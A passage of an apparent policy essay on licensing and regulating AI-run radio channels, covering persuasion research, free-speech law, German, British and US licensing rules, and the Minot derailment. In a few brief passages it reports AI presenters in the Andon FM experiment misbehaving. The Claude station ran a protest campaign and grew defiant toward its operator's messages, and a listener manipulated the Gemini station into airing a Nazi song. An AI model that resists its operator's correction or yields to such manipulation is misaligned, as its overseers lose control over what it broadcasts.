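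Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which the researchers put at roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by about ten points.

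These results show that current AI can change political opinions, but they don't establish that an AI channel could. A presenter addressing a whole audience cannot answer each listener's objections, so a channel would probably lose the extra effect of conversation. Its inability to tailor arguments would matter little, since tailoring had little effect. It could still fill a broadcast with factual claims, true or false. The participants were also paid to read and respond, whereas many people listen to the radio while doing something else.

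One experiment came closer to broadcasting because its participants only read a message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues showed 25,982 people messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues. The messages changed opinions, but the most advanced models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. If the same is true of speech, an operator could run a persuasive channel on a cheap model, and a regulator could not identify the influential channels by the model they use.

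Experiments with a single message are still a poor guide to the effects of a channel that people hear every day. The best evidence on continuing exposure comes from human broadcasters. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, a small shift but enough to decide a close election. The shift depended on many people watching the channel, so reach still matters to the argument. No experiment has yet measured the effect of listening to an AI presenter for months.

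### Whether AI output is protected speech

An American legislature would need none of these justifications if the First Amendment did not protect what an AI channel says. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered this possibility in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself in 2024. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

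In May 2025 she allowed most of the claims to continue. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words a language model strings together should qualify. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling left the question open and did not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

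The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives AI companies a better argument. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the political views they express. The majority reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed (Brown, *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An operator that gives an AI station a format and a set of rules could argue that it does the same.

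The operator's difficulty is that it may not have made the choice the government wants to regulate. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if its owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to work out what that means. Andon left much more to its agents. It could plausibly call the Claude station as a whole its own expression, but it would have trouble saying the same of the station's campaign over the Minneapolis shooting. An operator might also hesitate to claim an agent's words as its own, because it would then find it harder to disown them if they defamed someone.

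Scholars disagree about whether anybody else's rights are involved. Brown considers whether the AI system, its developer or the people who receive its output might have such rights. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton have argued that a system could become independent enough for its speech to be its own and not any human's. Tim Wu regards such systems as tools that carry other people's communications. Brown doubts that current systems can hold a right to speak for their own sake. People sometimes speak without thinking, but they can later endorse or reject what they said, and he sees little reason to believe that AI systems can. He also asks what a right would protect if the system has no interests. He acknowledges that philosophers are unsure whether AI systems are conscious, so this part of the argument could change.

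The model supplier's claim rests on training. Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom Brown discusses, argue that companies train models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, often in line with their own views. Brown is cautious about this argument because American law has usually protected conduct as expression only if someone intends a message that an audience would recognise. A rule that stops a chatbot from becoming too sexual may not convey any message. The supplier's claim is weaker still for a channel it did not set up and may not know about.

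An argument based on listeners' rights does not depend on finding a speaker who has rights. Cass Sunstein bases this argument on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal but recognised that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. Sunstein argues that the government must justify any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. Marco Bassini reaches a similar conclusion for Europe, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. By this reasoning, a law against AI commentary on abortion would restrict the audience's rights whether or not the AI presenter has any.

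But the listener's right can also support regulation. In *Red Lion*, the Court upheld the duty to carry replies because the public had a right to hear them. Brown finds the same division in the work of the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who argues that citizens have a right to good information. That right could mean that governments should leave information providers alone, or that they may require private media, and perhaps chatbots, to present different views fairly. Listeners have an interest in hearing both an AI channel's opinions and the answers to them, so appealing to listeners' interests does not decide which policy is right.

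American courts will nevertheless probably protect most of what AI channels broadcast. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content, including much that is harmful. According to Mei, the Supreme Court has become less concerned since the 1970s with keeping information circulating and more concerned with the autonomy of whoever edits it. Mei warns that the First Amendment is turning into a general veto on laws meant to protect democratic debate. A court that shared this concern could build on the older cases, but the recent ones favor editorial autonomy.

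### Limited attention and shared models

If frequencies are no longer scarce, the argument for regulation might rest on scarce attention instead. People have only so many hours to listen, so a channel with a large audience leaves less time for others. Brown cites an estimate that the top 1% of authors on Twitter, now X, received 80% of the views. On this view, a government could require whoever holds so much attention to share it, as the FCC required WGCB to share its frequency.

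The analogy between limited attention and limited spectrum fails at the step that mattered most in *Red Lion*, because the government does not assign attention to one speaker and forbid others to compete for it. Attention was also limited in 1974, when most cities had one newspaper, and the Court still refused to make the *Miami Herald* print a reply. An American court that accepted the attention argument would have to explain why it did not apply to every popular newspaper. The argument is also weak for most AI channels, because they attract very little attention.

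The other reason that might reach AI is that a few companies supply the leading models. A listener might switch between twenty separately run AI stations and hear the same model's tendencies on all of them. Abiri sees a broader change of this kind, from many mostly local media organisations to a public sphere dominated by three or four global technology companies. This concentration is closer to what Congress feared in the 1920s than the attention argument is. Whether this concern applies to AI stations still depends on the facts. Andon's results do not show that one model takes the same political line on every station, and operators can use downloadable models from other developers.

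*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) argues, by contrast, that chatbots compete with each other and with every other source of information, and that this competition can correct much of the bias and falsehood in their output. Zhang therefore considers licensing and bans on particular content unnecessary and harmful to competition, but supports transparency, audits and measures against concentration, because competition works only if people can compare sources and move between them. The argument is more convincing for a chatbot that a user is questioning than for an AI radio presenter in the background, whose listeners have less occasion to check a claim against another source.

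American law would allow a government to address the concentration of suppliers, within limits. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that governments may enforce competition law to give citizens access to many sources, but may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". TechFreedom's example of a permitted rule is the law in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which made cable companies carry local television stations. A cable company controlled the only wire into the subscriber's television and could shut out any station. The law dealt with this bottleneck without favouring any viewpoint, and the Court upheld it in 1997. By analogy, Congress might stop a dominant model supplier from refusing to serve rival broadcasters, but it could not require the supplier's models to give both sides of a political question.

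TechFreedom goes too far when it says that *Moody* clearly held Florida's protection for political candidates unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and it never mentioned *Red Lion*. In a footnote to *Red Lion*, the Court had declined to decide whether the government could require media to carry more voices where economics, rather than a shortage of frequencies, limited their number. It ruled out such a requirement for print in 1974. It has not ruled on one for a medium in which a machine generates the words, but its language in *Moody* suggests it would probably not allow one.

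European law permits more regulation, since Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted rules on what licensed channels must include. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), it upheld the withdrawal of a licence from a television station that had repeatedly favoured one political party in its news. The state must still show that a rule is proportionate, and a licence requirement for a stream with thirty listeners would probably fail that test.

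The European Union also has the Digital Services Act, which applies whether or not a service counts as a broadcast. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate. Abiri considers it better suited to generative AI than the AI Act, because legislators designed it for online media. However, these duties would fall on a large platform that carried an AI channel, and an operator streaming from its own website would escape them.

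A German legislature could therefore require an AI station with a large audience to reflect a range of opinion, based on its influence alone. Congress could currently impose this duty only on a station that uses a public frequency, and it would lose that power too if the Supreme Court overturned *Red Lion*.

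## Can an AI-run channel hold a broadcast licence?

Germany has licensed a station on which AI does all the presenting, but the company that runs the station holds the licence. The operator, Antenne Deutschland, launched Absolut Radio AI as an internet stream on 18 July 2023, and by early September it was also on DAB+ digital radio around Braunschweig in northern Germany. According to Antenne Deutschland's *Absolut Radio AI* (2023), the only presenter was a synthetic voice called kAI, which ran on technology from another company, Radio.Cloud. The trade magazine Radio World reported that the AI created the schedule and programmed the breaks using parameters the broadcaster had set in advance.

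### How Absolut Radio AI got its licence

Antenne Deutschland then applied to distribute the station nationally. The company's head office is in Garching, near Munich, so the application went to the Bavarian media authority, the BLM. National stations also need the consent of the ZAK, a commission through which Germany's 14 media authorities decide such cases together.

The Bavarian part of the procedure was quick. The BLM's *10. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Aufsicht und Inhalteregulierung des Medienrats* (2024) records that Antenne Deutschland's chief executive, Mirko Drenger, presented the station to a committee of the BLM's Media Council on 26 September 2024. The committee recommended approval at the same meeting, with no time limit but subject to the ZAK's consent. The full council approved the station three weeks later, on 17 October.

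The BLM's president, Thorsten Schmiege, said there had been no comparable review inside or outside Germany. Radio World's *Bavaria Approves All AI DAB+ Station* reported that he named transparency, labelling and control by the editorial team as the decisive factors. The labelling is easy to verify, because the station plays a slogan telling listeners that artificial intelligence is presenting. WorldDAB's *BLM approves Germany's first AI radio station* (2024) describes the station as "managed by humans".

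Schmiege's statement leaves open what control by the editorial team means in practice. It could mean that staff read every text before it goes out, as they did at Couleur 3, or that they choose the topics, set the limits and listen to a sample afterwards. Absolut Radio AI is a conventional station with synthetic voices if its staff work the first way, and an AI channel if they work the second way. The precedent is much more useful to operators of unsupervised channels in the second case.

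Antenne Deutschland's *Audio-Revolution im Digitalradio* (2026), a press release from June, states that the company received a national licence for the station in 2025, which implies that the ZAK consented. The company seems to have made little use of the licence. Its January brochure for advertisers, *Mediadaten 2026* (2026), listed the station as available online and, on digital radio, only around Braunschweig. The June press release did not include it among the company's six national stations. Antenne Deutschland also operates the 16-slot national digital platform that carries those six stations, and it rents out the slots it does not use. To give the AI station a national slot, it would therefore probably have to give up either a tenant or one of its established stations.

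The approval covered one station, but AI presenters can appear on others. In August, two months before the BLM's decision, Antenne Deutschland (2024) said that kAI had already filled in on another of its stations, Absolut Top, and suggested that AI presenters could cover for staff who were ill or on holiday. A regulator that examines AI only when somebody applies for an "AI station" would miss this use.

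### What a licence does

A broadcast licence gives a particular person or company permission to run a service, and the regulator checks who that is. For example, in June 2025 the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia licensed a small station called K-Radio to a company that was still being set up. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschlüsse der 36. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2025) made the licence conditional on the company being legally formed and on a named individual providing a clean criminal-record certificate. An AI agent has no criminal record to check, so this kind of check can only cover the people behind it.

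An applicant for a national German licence must give its name and address, the programme's content, category and duration, the transmission technology and the intended area. The *Medienstaatsvertrag* does not specifically require it to describe how it produces the programme or who approves the words. However, a licensee must report any change in the relevant circumstances without delay. The BLM approved Absolut Radio AI partly because editors controlled it, so withdrawing the editors would very probably count as such a change. Whether replacing the language model would count is less clear. Andon FM's experience suggests that it should, since the Gemini station filled with jargon after a change of model. A regulator could make this clear by listing model changes in the licence as something the operator has to report.

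Many licences expire, American ones after at most eight years, so the regulator can regularly review the station's record. The permission that the BLM committee recommended for Absolut Radio AI has no end date, because Bavaria instead limits how long a station can use transmission capacity. At the same meeting, the committee recommended giving Radio Oberland, a local station, its FM frequencies until June 2030 and its digital capacity until June 2031, each with a two-year extension that the BLM could revoke if the station no longer qualified. An internet station uses no such capacity, so it would have no scheduled review unless the law set a date. Even eight years would be too long for an AI channel, because the model running it can change within months. The Gemini station on Andon FM ran on three different models in its first six months.

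Finally, a regulator can withdraw a licence. Under the German treaty, it must do so if a national broadcaster's ownership changes in a way that the regulator could not have approved. Withdrawal is a serious threat to a company that has invested in a studio, staff and a frequency. The operator of an AI stream has invested much less and could start again the same day under another name. Withdrawal would therefore have little effect unless the regulator also refused new licences to the same owners.

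### Who may hold one

German law allows only a natural or legal person to hold a national licence. The holder must have full legal capacity, and a court must not have taken away its right to hold public office. It must be based in the European Union or the European Economic Area, where courts can reach it, and it must offer assurance that it will obey the law. If the holder is a company, its legal representatives must meet the personal conditions. An AI agent cannot meet those conditions, whether as the applicant or as a company's legal representative.

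The treaty also excludes political parties, voters' associations, foreign state bodies, most German public bodies, and companies affiliated with any of them. Churches and universities may hold licences. A party could not avoid the exclusion by using an AI presenter, because it applies to the licence holder.

In Britain, Ofcom must be satisfied that an applicant is fit and proper to hold a licence. The Broadcasting Act 1990 disqualifies bodies whose aims are mainly political and the companies they control. In the United States, the FCC considers an applicant's citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications. The Communications Act bars foreign governments and foreign citizens from holding broadcast licences and limits foreign ownership of companies that hold them, but it does not exclude political parties.

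None of the three countries would license an AI system itself, but all three could license a company that used one if the company qualified and really controlled the service.

### The German exemption for small streams

Germany is the only one of the three that has had to decide how many amateur internet channels to license, because its definition of broadcasting covers live streams. Under the treaty in force before 2020, a service did not count as broadcasting if fewer than 500 people could access it at once. Many people who streamed video games from home could exceed that number.

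In 2017 the ZAK decided that PietSmietTV, a 24-hour Twitch channel run by a group of video-game commentators, was unlicensed broadcasting. The group closed the channel rather than apply for a licence. The newspaper *Bild* took a similar dispute over its live video programmes to court, and in 2019 the Berlin administrative court agreed with the regional media authority that the programmes counted as broadcasting. These decisions followed the wording of the law, but the law required even a few people streaming with a webcam to go through a procedure designed for national television.

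The 2020 treaty exempts a programme from licensing if it has only minor importance for the formation of opinion, or if it averages fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months and is not expected to reach that number. The media authority certifies the exemption on request. The rules on who may hold a licence still apply to exempt broadcasters, except for the requirement of full legal capacity, and the authority can demand the same information from them as from an applicant.

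Under this rule, none of the Andon FM stations would need a licence, because their audiences are far too small. The Claude station might have had trouble showing that its protest campaign had only minor importance in forming opinion, but a small audience is enough by itself to qualify for the exemption.

The exemption makes sense for human streamers but less sense for AI channels. An unsupervised station, SARC-FM, has broadcast since 8 June 2026 with two AI presenters who discuss the day's AI news. According to its developer, Arno Selhorst, the station aired 7,368 spoken items in its first 82 days, about 90 a day, and nobody wrote the scripts, chose the music or planned the schedule (Januschewsky 2026, *SARC-FM*). If its average audience stays under 20,000, it needs no licence, and no authority will ask about the editorial control that the BLM considered decisive for Absolut Radio AI. In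 practice, licensing then covers the AI stations that have an editorial team but misses many that don't.

The treaty also applies the threshold to each programme separately. A human streamer can host one programme at a time, but an operator with AI presenters can run a hundred. If each had 5,000 listeners, the operator would reach half a million people without needing a licence. To judge a company's power over opinion in television, German law already adds together all the channels in which the company owns at least 25%. Applying the same method to the 20,000 threshold would close the gap without affecting anyone who runs one small station.

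### CGTN and the test of control

British law requires a broadcast licensee to control the licensed service. In February 2021, Ofcom withdrew the licence for China Global Television Network (CGTN), the international news channel of Chinese state television, because the licensee did not meet this requirement. After an investigation, Ofcom had concluded that the licensee, Star China Media Limited, distributed the channel in Britain but had no editorial responsibility for it.

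CGTN had proposed moving the licence to another company, China Global Television Network Corporation. Ofcom refused because the application lacked crucial information and because the company was disqualified as politically controlled, since its parent body was ultimately controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Ofcom had also found that CGTN had breached its rules on impartiality and fairness, and it fined Star China Media £225,000 for those breaches a month after withdrawing the licence. The withdrawal did not depend on the breaches, because Star China Media would have been the wrong licensee whatever CGTN broadcast.

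The wording of the law suggests that a channel that no person edits could still pass the same test. For television, the Communications Act 2003 treats whoever has general control over which programmes a service includes as its provider, whether or not they control the content of each programme. A broadcaster can therefore buy a finished series or carry a live debate and remain the provider. By the same reasoning, an operator that chooses an AI channel's format, writes its instructions and can remove a show would probably have general control, even if the operator never read a script.

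In CGTN's case, an identifiable organisation other than the licensee was making the decisions. If an AI agent makes a channel's decisions, there is no other legal person to treat as the provider, except possibly the model supplier. The supplier would rarely qualify, since a company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not usually decide what a particular radio station broadcasts. Andon Labs replaced the models on its stations and eventually paused the Grok station, which are decisions that the provider of a service makes.

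However, a power the operator never uses might not satisfy a regulator. The GPT station ran for months without trouble, so Andon had little reason to step in. Andon's automatic messages to the Claude station only made that agent more defiant. A regulator could reasonably ask whether anyone at the company knew what was on air and how quickly they could have stopped it.

The FCC has a comparable test for licensees that may have handed their stations to somebody else, based on who controls the programming, the staff and the finances. On Andon FM, the agents chose the programmes and spent the money, and there was no staff. An American licensee that ran a station this way would have difficulty proving its control with the usual evidence. It would need other evidence, such as its instructions to the model, its spending limits and a record of when it had stepped in.

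The British statute therefore seems to require less than the BLM did, since general control could be enough in Britain, while the BLM relied on an editorial team. The Bavarian standard would admit fewer AI channels and require staff that many operators want to do without, but those staff would catch more of the channels' mistakes. A workable standard between the two would require a named person who can hear the output, receives alerts about it and can take the channel off the air within minutes.

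After CGTN lost its British licence, the French regulator found in March 2021 that the channel fell under French jurisdiction because it used a French company's satellites. A European convention on cross-border television then allowed it to reach British viewers again. An AI channel on the internet can reach them without a satellite company.

### Model, operator, channel or distributor

A legislature that wanted to license AI channels would have to choose what to license, and one option is the model. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose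 models. The companies would have had to test their models before release, manage the risks and report harmful incidents.

Congress did not enact the framework. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to hold a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a powerful model would be disastrous. Some people still support official checks before release, but the United States has no federal licence for AI models.

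A model licence would serve a different purpose. Its supporters wanted to stop companies from releasing systems that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A model could pass every test for those dangers and still announce invented sponsors or repeat the same weather report for weeks. These failures depend on the operator's instructions and software, and on what the agent has said since the channel started. Withdrawing the licence would also not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

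Licensing the distributor would be simpler to administer, since a few platforms carry many channels. Distributors can also act quickly, as Twitch did when it suspended *Nothing, Forever*. But a platform that could lose its licence over one AI channel would have good reason to remove any channel that seemed controversial. A distributor may also know little about what it carries and have no power to change it, as in the CGTN case.

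That leaves the operator and the channel, which German and British law already combine by licensing a company to run a particular service. This is the best arrangement for AI channels too. The operator can pay a fine, answer questions and change the AI's instructions. Tying the licence to the channel lets the regulator demand more of a news station than of a dance music station. But AI makes new channels so cheap that applications could overwhelm the regulator. It would be more practical to license the operator once and have it notify the regulator of each new channel, with a full application only for channels that attract large audiences.

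This arrangement would not cover the model supplier, but a rule in Germany's media treaty could bring it in. When regulators judge a company's power over opinion in television, they also count channels the company does not own if it regularly supplies a substantial part of their airtime. Legislators wrote the rule for companies that produce programmes, so it might not apply to a model supplier, which sells a tool. It also does not cover radio. But if one model came to write most of the talk on hundreds of stations, a similar rule would let a regulator measure the supplier's influence without licensing the model.

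### How licences give governments leverage over speech

The main objection to licensing AI channels is that a government can use a licence to influence what the holder says, even without withdrawing it. The FCC very rarely takes a station off the air because of its programmes (WLBT in Mississippi is the best-known exception), but a station whose business depends on its licence has to take an official's displeasure seriously.

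Events in the United States in 2025 strengthened this objection. On 15 September the comedian Jimmy Kimmel said on his ABC programme that Trump's supporters were trying to present the man accused of killing the activist Charlie Kirk as anything other than one of them. Two days later the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, criticised the remarks in a podcast interview. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, adding that if companies did not take action over Kimmel, there would be more work for the FCC. That day Nexstar, which owned many of the local stations that carried the programme, announced that it would stop showing it, and ABC suspended the programme. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna. The programme returned to ABC after six days, and to Nexstar's stations a few days later.

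Carr relied on the traditional justification that licensees have a duty to serve the public interest. He denied threatening to revoke any licences over Kimmel and said the local stations had decided for themselves that the programme did not suit their communities. Stations can drop a network programme, and Nexstar may have disliked this one, but Carr's remarks and Nexstar's pending purchase make it impossible to be sure that Nexstar chose freely. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the FCC, compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat.

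The FCC went further on 28 April 2026, when its Media Bureau ordered ABC to file early renewal applications for all its stations, none of which was due for renewal before 2028. FCC rules let the agency demand an early application when it considers one essential to an investigation. Since March 2025 it had been investigating whether diversity programmes at ABC and its parent company, Disney, involved unlawful discrimination. Employment discrimination is a proper subject for a renewal because FCC rules forbid it, but the FCC was also pursuing ABC over a candidate's appearance on the talk show *The View*. In a May filing, ABC argued that the agency's actions, taken together, threatened to "chill critical protected speech" (TV Technology, *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to 'Chill Critical Protected Speech'*). It also accused the FCC of ignoring similar programmes on talk radio. FCC commissioner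 Anna Gomez praised Disney for resisting.

The review was still in progress in July. Rowe reported in *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor in* (2026) that Carr intended to take account of ABC's decision not to broadcast an address in which Trump accused China of obtaining millions of voter files. Choosing whether to carry a president's speech live is an ordinary editorial decision. If that choice can count against a network in a review of its licences, the review is partly about the network's news judgment, whatever prompted it.

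The Constitution limits this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a broadcaster that sues its regulator must then deal with it for years, and a threat can work long before a judge considers it.

Licensed AI channels would probably be more exposed to such pressure. Kimmel's suspension became national news because millions of people noticed he was gone, and he could speak about it when he returned. An operator that wanted to please a regulator could make an AI presenter stop mentioning a subject immediately by adding one line to its instructions. No employee would have to carry out the order, so none could resign over it, and no presenter would disappear for the audience to ask about. A licence for models would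 be even more dangerous, because pressure on one supplier could change what thousands of channels say. This is a strong reason not to license the political content of AI channels, even where the law would allow it.

### Regulators kept at a distance from government

The usual European reply is that licensing is safe if the government does not control the regulator. The BLM, for example, describes itself in *Erstes KI-Reallabor für die Medienbranche in Bayern* (2026) as independent and *staatsfern*, or distant from the state. German constitutional law requires this distance. Bavaria's Media Council, which approved Absolut Radio AI, consists largely of people sent by churches, trade unions, business associations and other organisations. The German media authorities get most of their money from a share of the broadcasting contribution that households pay, so a government cannot simply cut their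 budget when it dislikes a decision.

The regulator's distance from government is not complete. BLM's minutes, *16. Sitzung des Medienrats der Bayerischen Landeszentrale für neue Medien* (2024), show Fabian Mehring, a serving Bavarian minister, taking part as a council member. He suggested that the council discuss whether social media users should have to identify themselves, and the chair called his suggestions a core task of the authority. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court held that politicians and other representatives of the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the public broadcaster ZDF. Under that limit, a minister can speak in such a body but needs the votes of many people who do not work for the government to get a proposal passed.

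The BLM has a different conflict of interest. It both supervises and promotes the Bavarian media industry, and planned to spend more than half of its 2025 budget on support, including training and local broadcasting. When it approved Absolut Radio AI, it stressed that media companies should be able to test AI in practice. There is no sign that this led it to overlook a problem, but an authority that wants a new industry to succeed may be slow to find fault with the industry's first example.

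A regulator can also be independent in law but not in practice. Hungary's parliament elects the members of its Media Council, and for years the governing party nominated all of them. In February 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, lost its Budapest frequency after the council refused to renew its licence, citing violations that were mostly late or missing reports on programme quotas. In the United States, the FCC has long had commissioners from both parties who serve fixed terms, but in December 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators that it was not an independent agency. A country considering licences for AI channels should therefore look at who appoints, funds and can dismiss the regulator before deciding how much power to give it.

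### Registration without prior approval

Regulators could instead require operators to identify themselves but not to get a licence. Britain does this for on-demand video. A provider must notify Ofcom before starting a service, and Ofcom can fine it if it breaks the rules. The German exemption for small streams is similar.

For AI channels, a register could record the operator's legal name, a contact who can stop the output at any hour, the model in use and where the channel appears. Anyone defamed by an AI presenter would then know whom to sue, and a regulator could see when one company operated a hundred stations. The official who kept the register could not delay a renewal or refuse an application. Registration would not prevent a bad channel from starting, but prior approval would not have prevented most of the failures on Andon FM either, since they developed after days or months on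 air.

A hostile government could use a registration list to find its critics, and American courts would probably be suspicious of a registration duty that covered every small speaker. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. A register limited to automated channels above a certain audience size would be easier to defend, particularly if operators had to identify themselves but faced no restrictions on the opinions their channels express.

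Licences and registers have little effect on an operator in another country who ignores them. Earlier in the meeting at which the BLM committee recommended Absolut Radio AI, staff told it that they had trouble enforcing German law against foreign websites, such as those streaming video from Al-Manar TV, which Germany has banned. The media authorities had offered to examine extremist websites and report the illegal ones to internet access providers, which could block them voluntarily under their own terms of service.

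## Who answers for a station when no person is at the microphone?

An American broadcaster can leave its station running with nobody in the building, but it stays responsible for everything the station transmits. The Communications Act forbids a licensee to transfer control of its station without the FCC's consent. The FCC has developed this rule into a broader principle that a licensee cannot delegate control. It may hire staff, buy programmes and sell blocks of airtime, but it must keep the final decision about what goes on air.

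### Control that a licensee cannot delegate

The principle developed when network contracts left local radio stations little freedom to reject programmes. In 1941 the FCC barred contracts that stopped stations from rejecting programmes they considered unsuitable, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules in *NBC v. United States* (1943). In a 1960 policy statement, the FCC said that responsibility for programming was personal to the licensee, who could not pass it to a network or an advertising agency. In penalty orders, it regularly refuses to excuse licensees for violations committed by employees or outside contractors. Ofcom applied a similar idea when it withdrew CGTN's British licence.

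In *Yale Broadcasting v. FCC* (1973), a federal appeals court considered how much a licensee must know about its own broadcasts. The FCC had told stations that they needed to know the content of songs that might promote illegal drugs. Yale's student-run station objected that this would mean listening to every record in advance. The court upheld the FCC, which had explained that stations could instead comply by monitoring songs as they played, or by considering and responding to public complaints.

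The FCC's explanation of its drug-lyrics policy suits AI channels well, although the policy came close to censorship and Justice William O. Douglas wanted the Supreme Court to review it for that reason. An operator cannot approve each sentence in advance without giving up the savings that made it choose an AI presenter, but it can have somebody listen to the output as it airs and can act on complaints. An operator that does neither does not know what its station is broadcasting, and by the FCC's reasoning it has given up control.

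### What unattended operation allows

Until 1995, a station needed a qualified person on duty to watch its transmitter. The FCC then allowed unattended operation because transmitters had become reliable and monitoring equipment had improved. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Radio Broadcast Services* (2026), do not require a station to ask permission before operating unattended.

The licensee must set up procedures for monitoring the transmitter and keep the measuring equipment calibrated. The people who control the transmitter must be able to turn it off at any time. If a fault threatens life or property, or is likely to disrupt other stations significantly, they have three minutes to end the transmission or reduce power enough to remove the excess radiation. For lesser faults, such as excessive power that causes no harmful interference, the limit is three hours. A fully automated station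 can run without anyone on call if its equipment shuts the transmitter down within these limits.

Each station must still name a chief operator in writing. This person, who can be a contractor at most radio stations, reviews the station's records at least once a week, signs and dates the log, and tells the licensee about any recurring problem. The station must keep its logs for two years, or longer if they concern a disaster, an FCC investigation or a complaint that the licensee knows about.

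All these rules concern the signal. The FCC's *Unattended Operation of Radio and Television Broadcast Stations*, a set of answers for broadcasters, explains that "unattended" refers to the transmitter "itself, not the entire station". At that time, a station still needed a staffed main studio in or near its community. The FCC abolished that requirement in 2017 and kept only the requirement to maintain a local or toll-free telephone number. The logs record equipment faults, tower lights and emergency alerts, but not what anyone said. In 1981, the FCC stopped requiring commercial radio stations to keep programme logs.

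An automated station must correct a stray radio signal within three minutes, but no rule sets a deadline for correcting a false report of an explosion. The Grok station on Andon FM, which kept streaming but hardly spoke, would have passed every technical test. The FCC had little reason to foresee such problems in 1995, when automation meant playing recordings that people had made or chosen.

### The Minot derailment

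The best-known argument against unstaffed stations is based on an accident near Minot, North Dakota. At 1:37 a.m. on 18 January 2002, a freight train derailed just outside the city and released about 146,700 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, a poisonous gas, almost at once. The cloud spread over an area where about 11,600 people lived. One man died and 11 people were seriously injured, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Canadian Pacific Railway Freight Train 292-16* (2004).

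Clear Channel, then the largest American radio company, owned six of the city's stations, including KCJB, the designated emergency station. The Nation's *Anyone Listening?* reported that almost ninety minutes passed before a warning went out on the radio. One resident near the tracks searched every station for an hour and found only music.

The NTSB found that one person was working at KCJB, contrary to the famous version of the story, in which nobody was there because a computer was running the station. It also found that the police department's calls went unanswered. The Nation reported that calls from residents had jammed the lines. Jay Meyers, a former Clear Channel executive responsible for the region, wrote in RBR's *The truth about Minot* that the police had out-of-date numbers and dialled the main switchboard, which nobody answered at night.

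The police also tried the Emergency Alert System, which lets officials interrupt a broadcast without the station's staff. It failed too, and the police and Clear Channel blamed each other. Clear Channel's chairman told a senator that the police had changed their frequency without informing the station and that a contractor had installed the equipment incorrectly, according to Jack Shafer in Slate. Lieutenant Fred Debowey of the Minot police said that Clear Channel's receiver was on the wrong frequency, but admitted that his own equipment had lost power and needed reprogramming. Meyers claimed that the police had never installed their system, which is hard to reconcile with Debowey's statement that it had passed an off-air test a few days earlier.

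In Radio World's *Reconsidering Minot and EAS*, a researcher who studied the accident blamed the failure on poor communication and untrained emergency staff rather than corporate ownership. The police could have asked the National Weather Service to send the alert, but Debowey said nobody had told them they could. Even a faster broadcast would have missed many people, because the derailment had cut power to 2,820 homes and businesses.

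These findings weaken the claim that automation caused the silence, but they don't clear the company. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg, who investigated the case, noted that Clear Channel never explained why none of its six stations put out an early warning. If hundreds of residents really were ringing KCJB, the calls themselves were a sign that something was wrong. He also described a 2005 train explosion near Texarkana, Arkansas, where officials did not use the alert system either. Clear Channel's local station had staff around the clock, and within 15 minutes of the first reports it was broadcasting live information from the police. Minot lacked a person the police could reach who would then interrupt the music.

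An AI presenter could do part of that job better than one tired employee, because software can answer hundreds of calls at once. But it would have to decide which callers to believe. On Andon FM, a listener persuaded the Gemini station to play a Nazi marching song, and a caller posing as a police officer might get a false evacuation order on air. Emergency messages should therefore reach an AI channel through a line that only the authorities can use, with a person at the other end. Internet streams currently have no duty to carry emergency alerts.

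### How viewers won the right to challenge a licence

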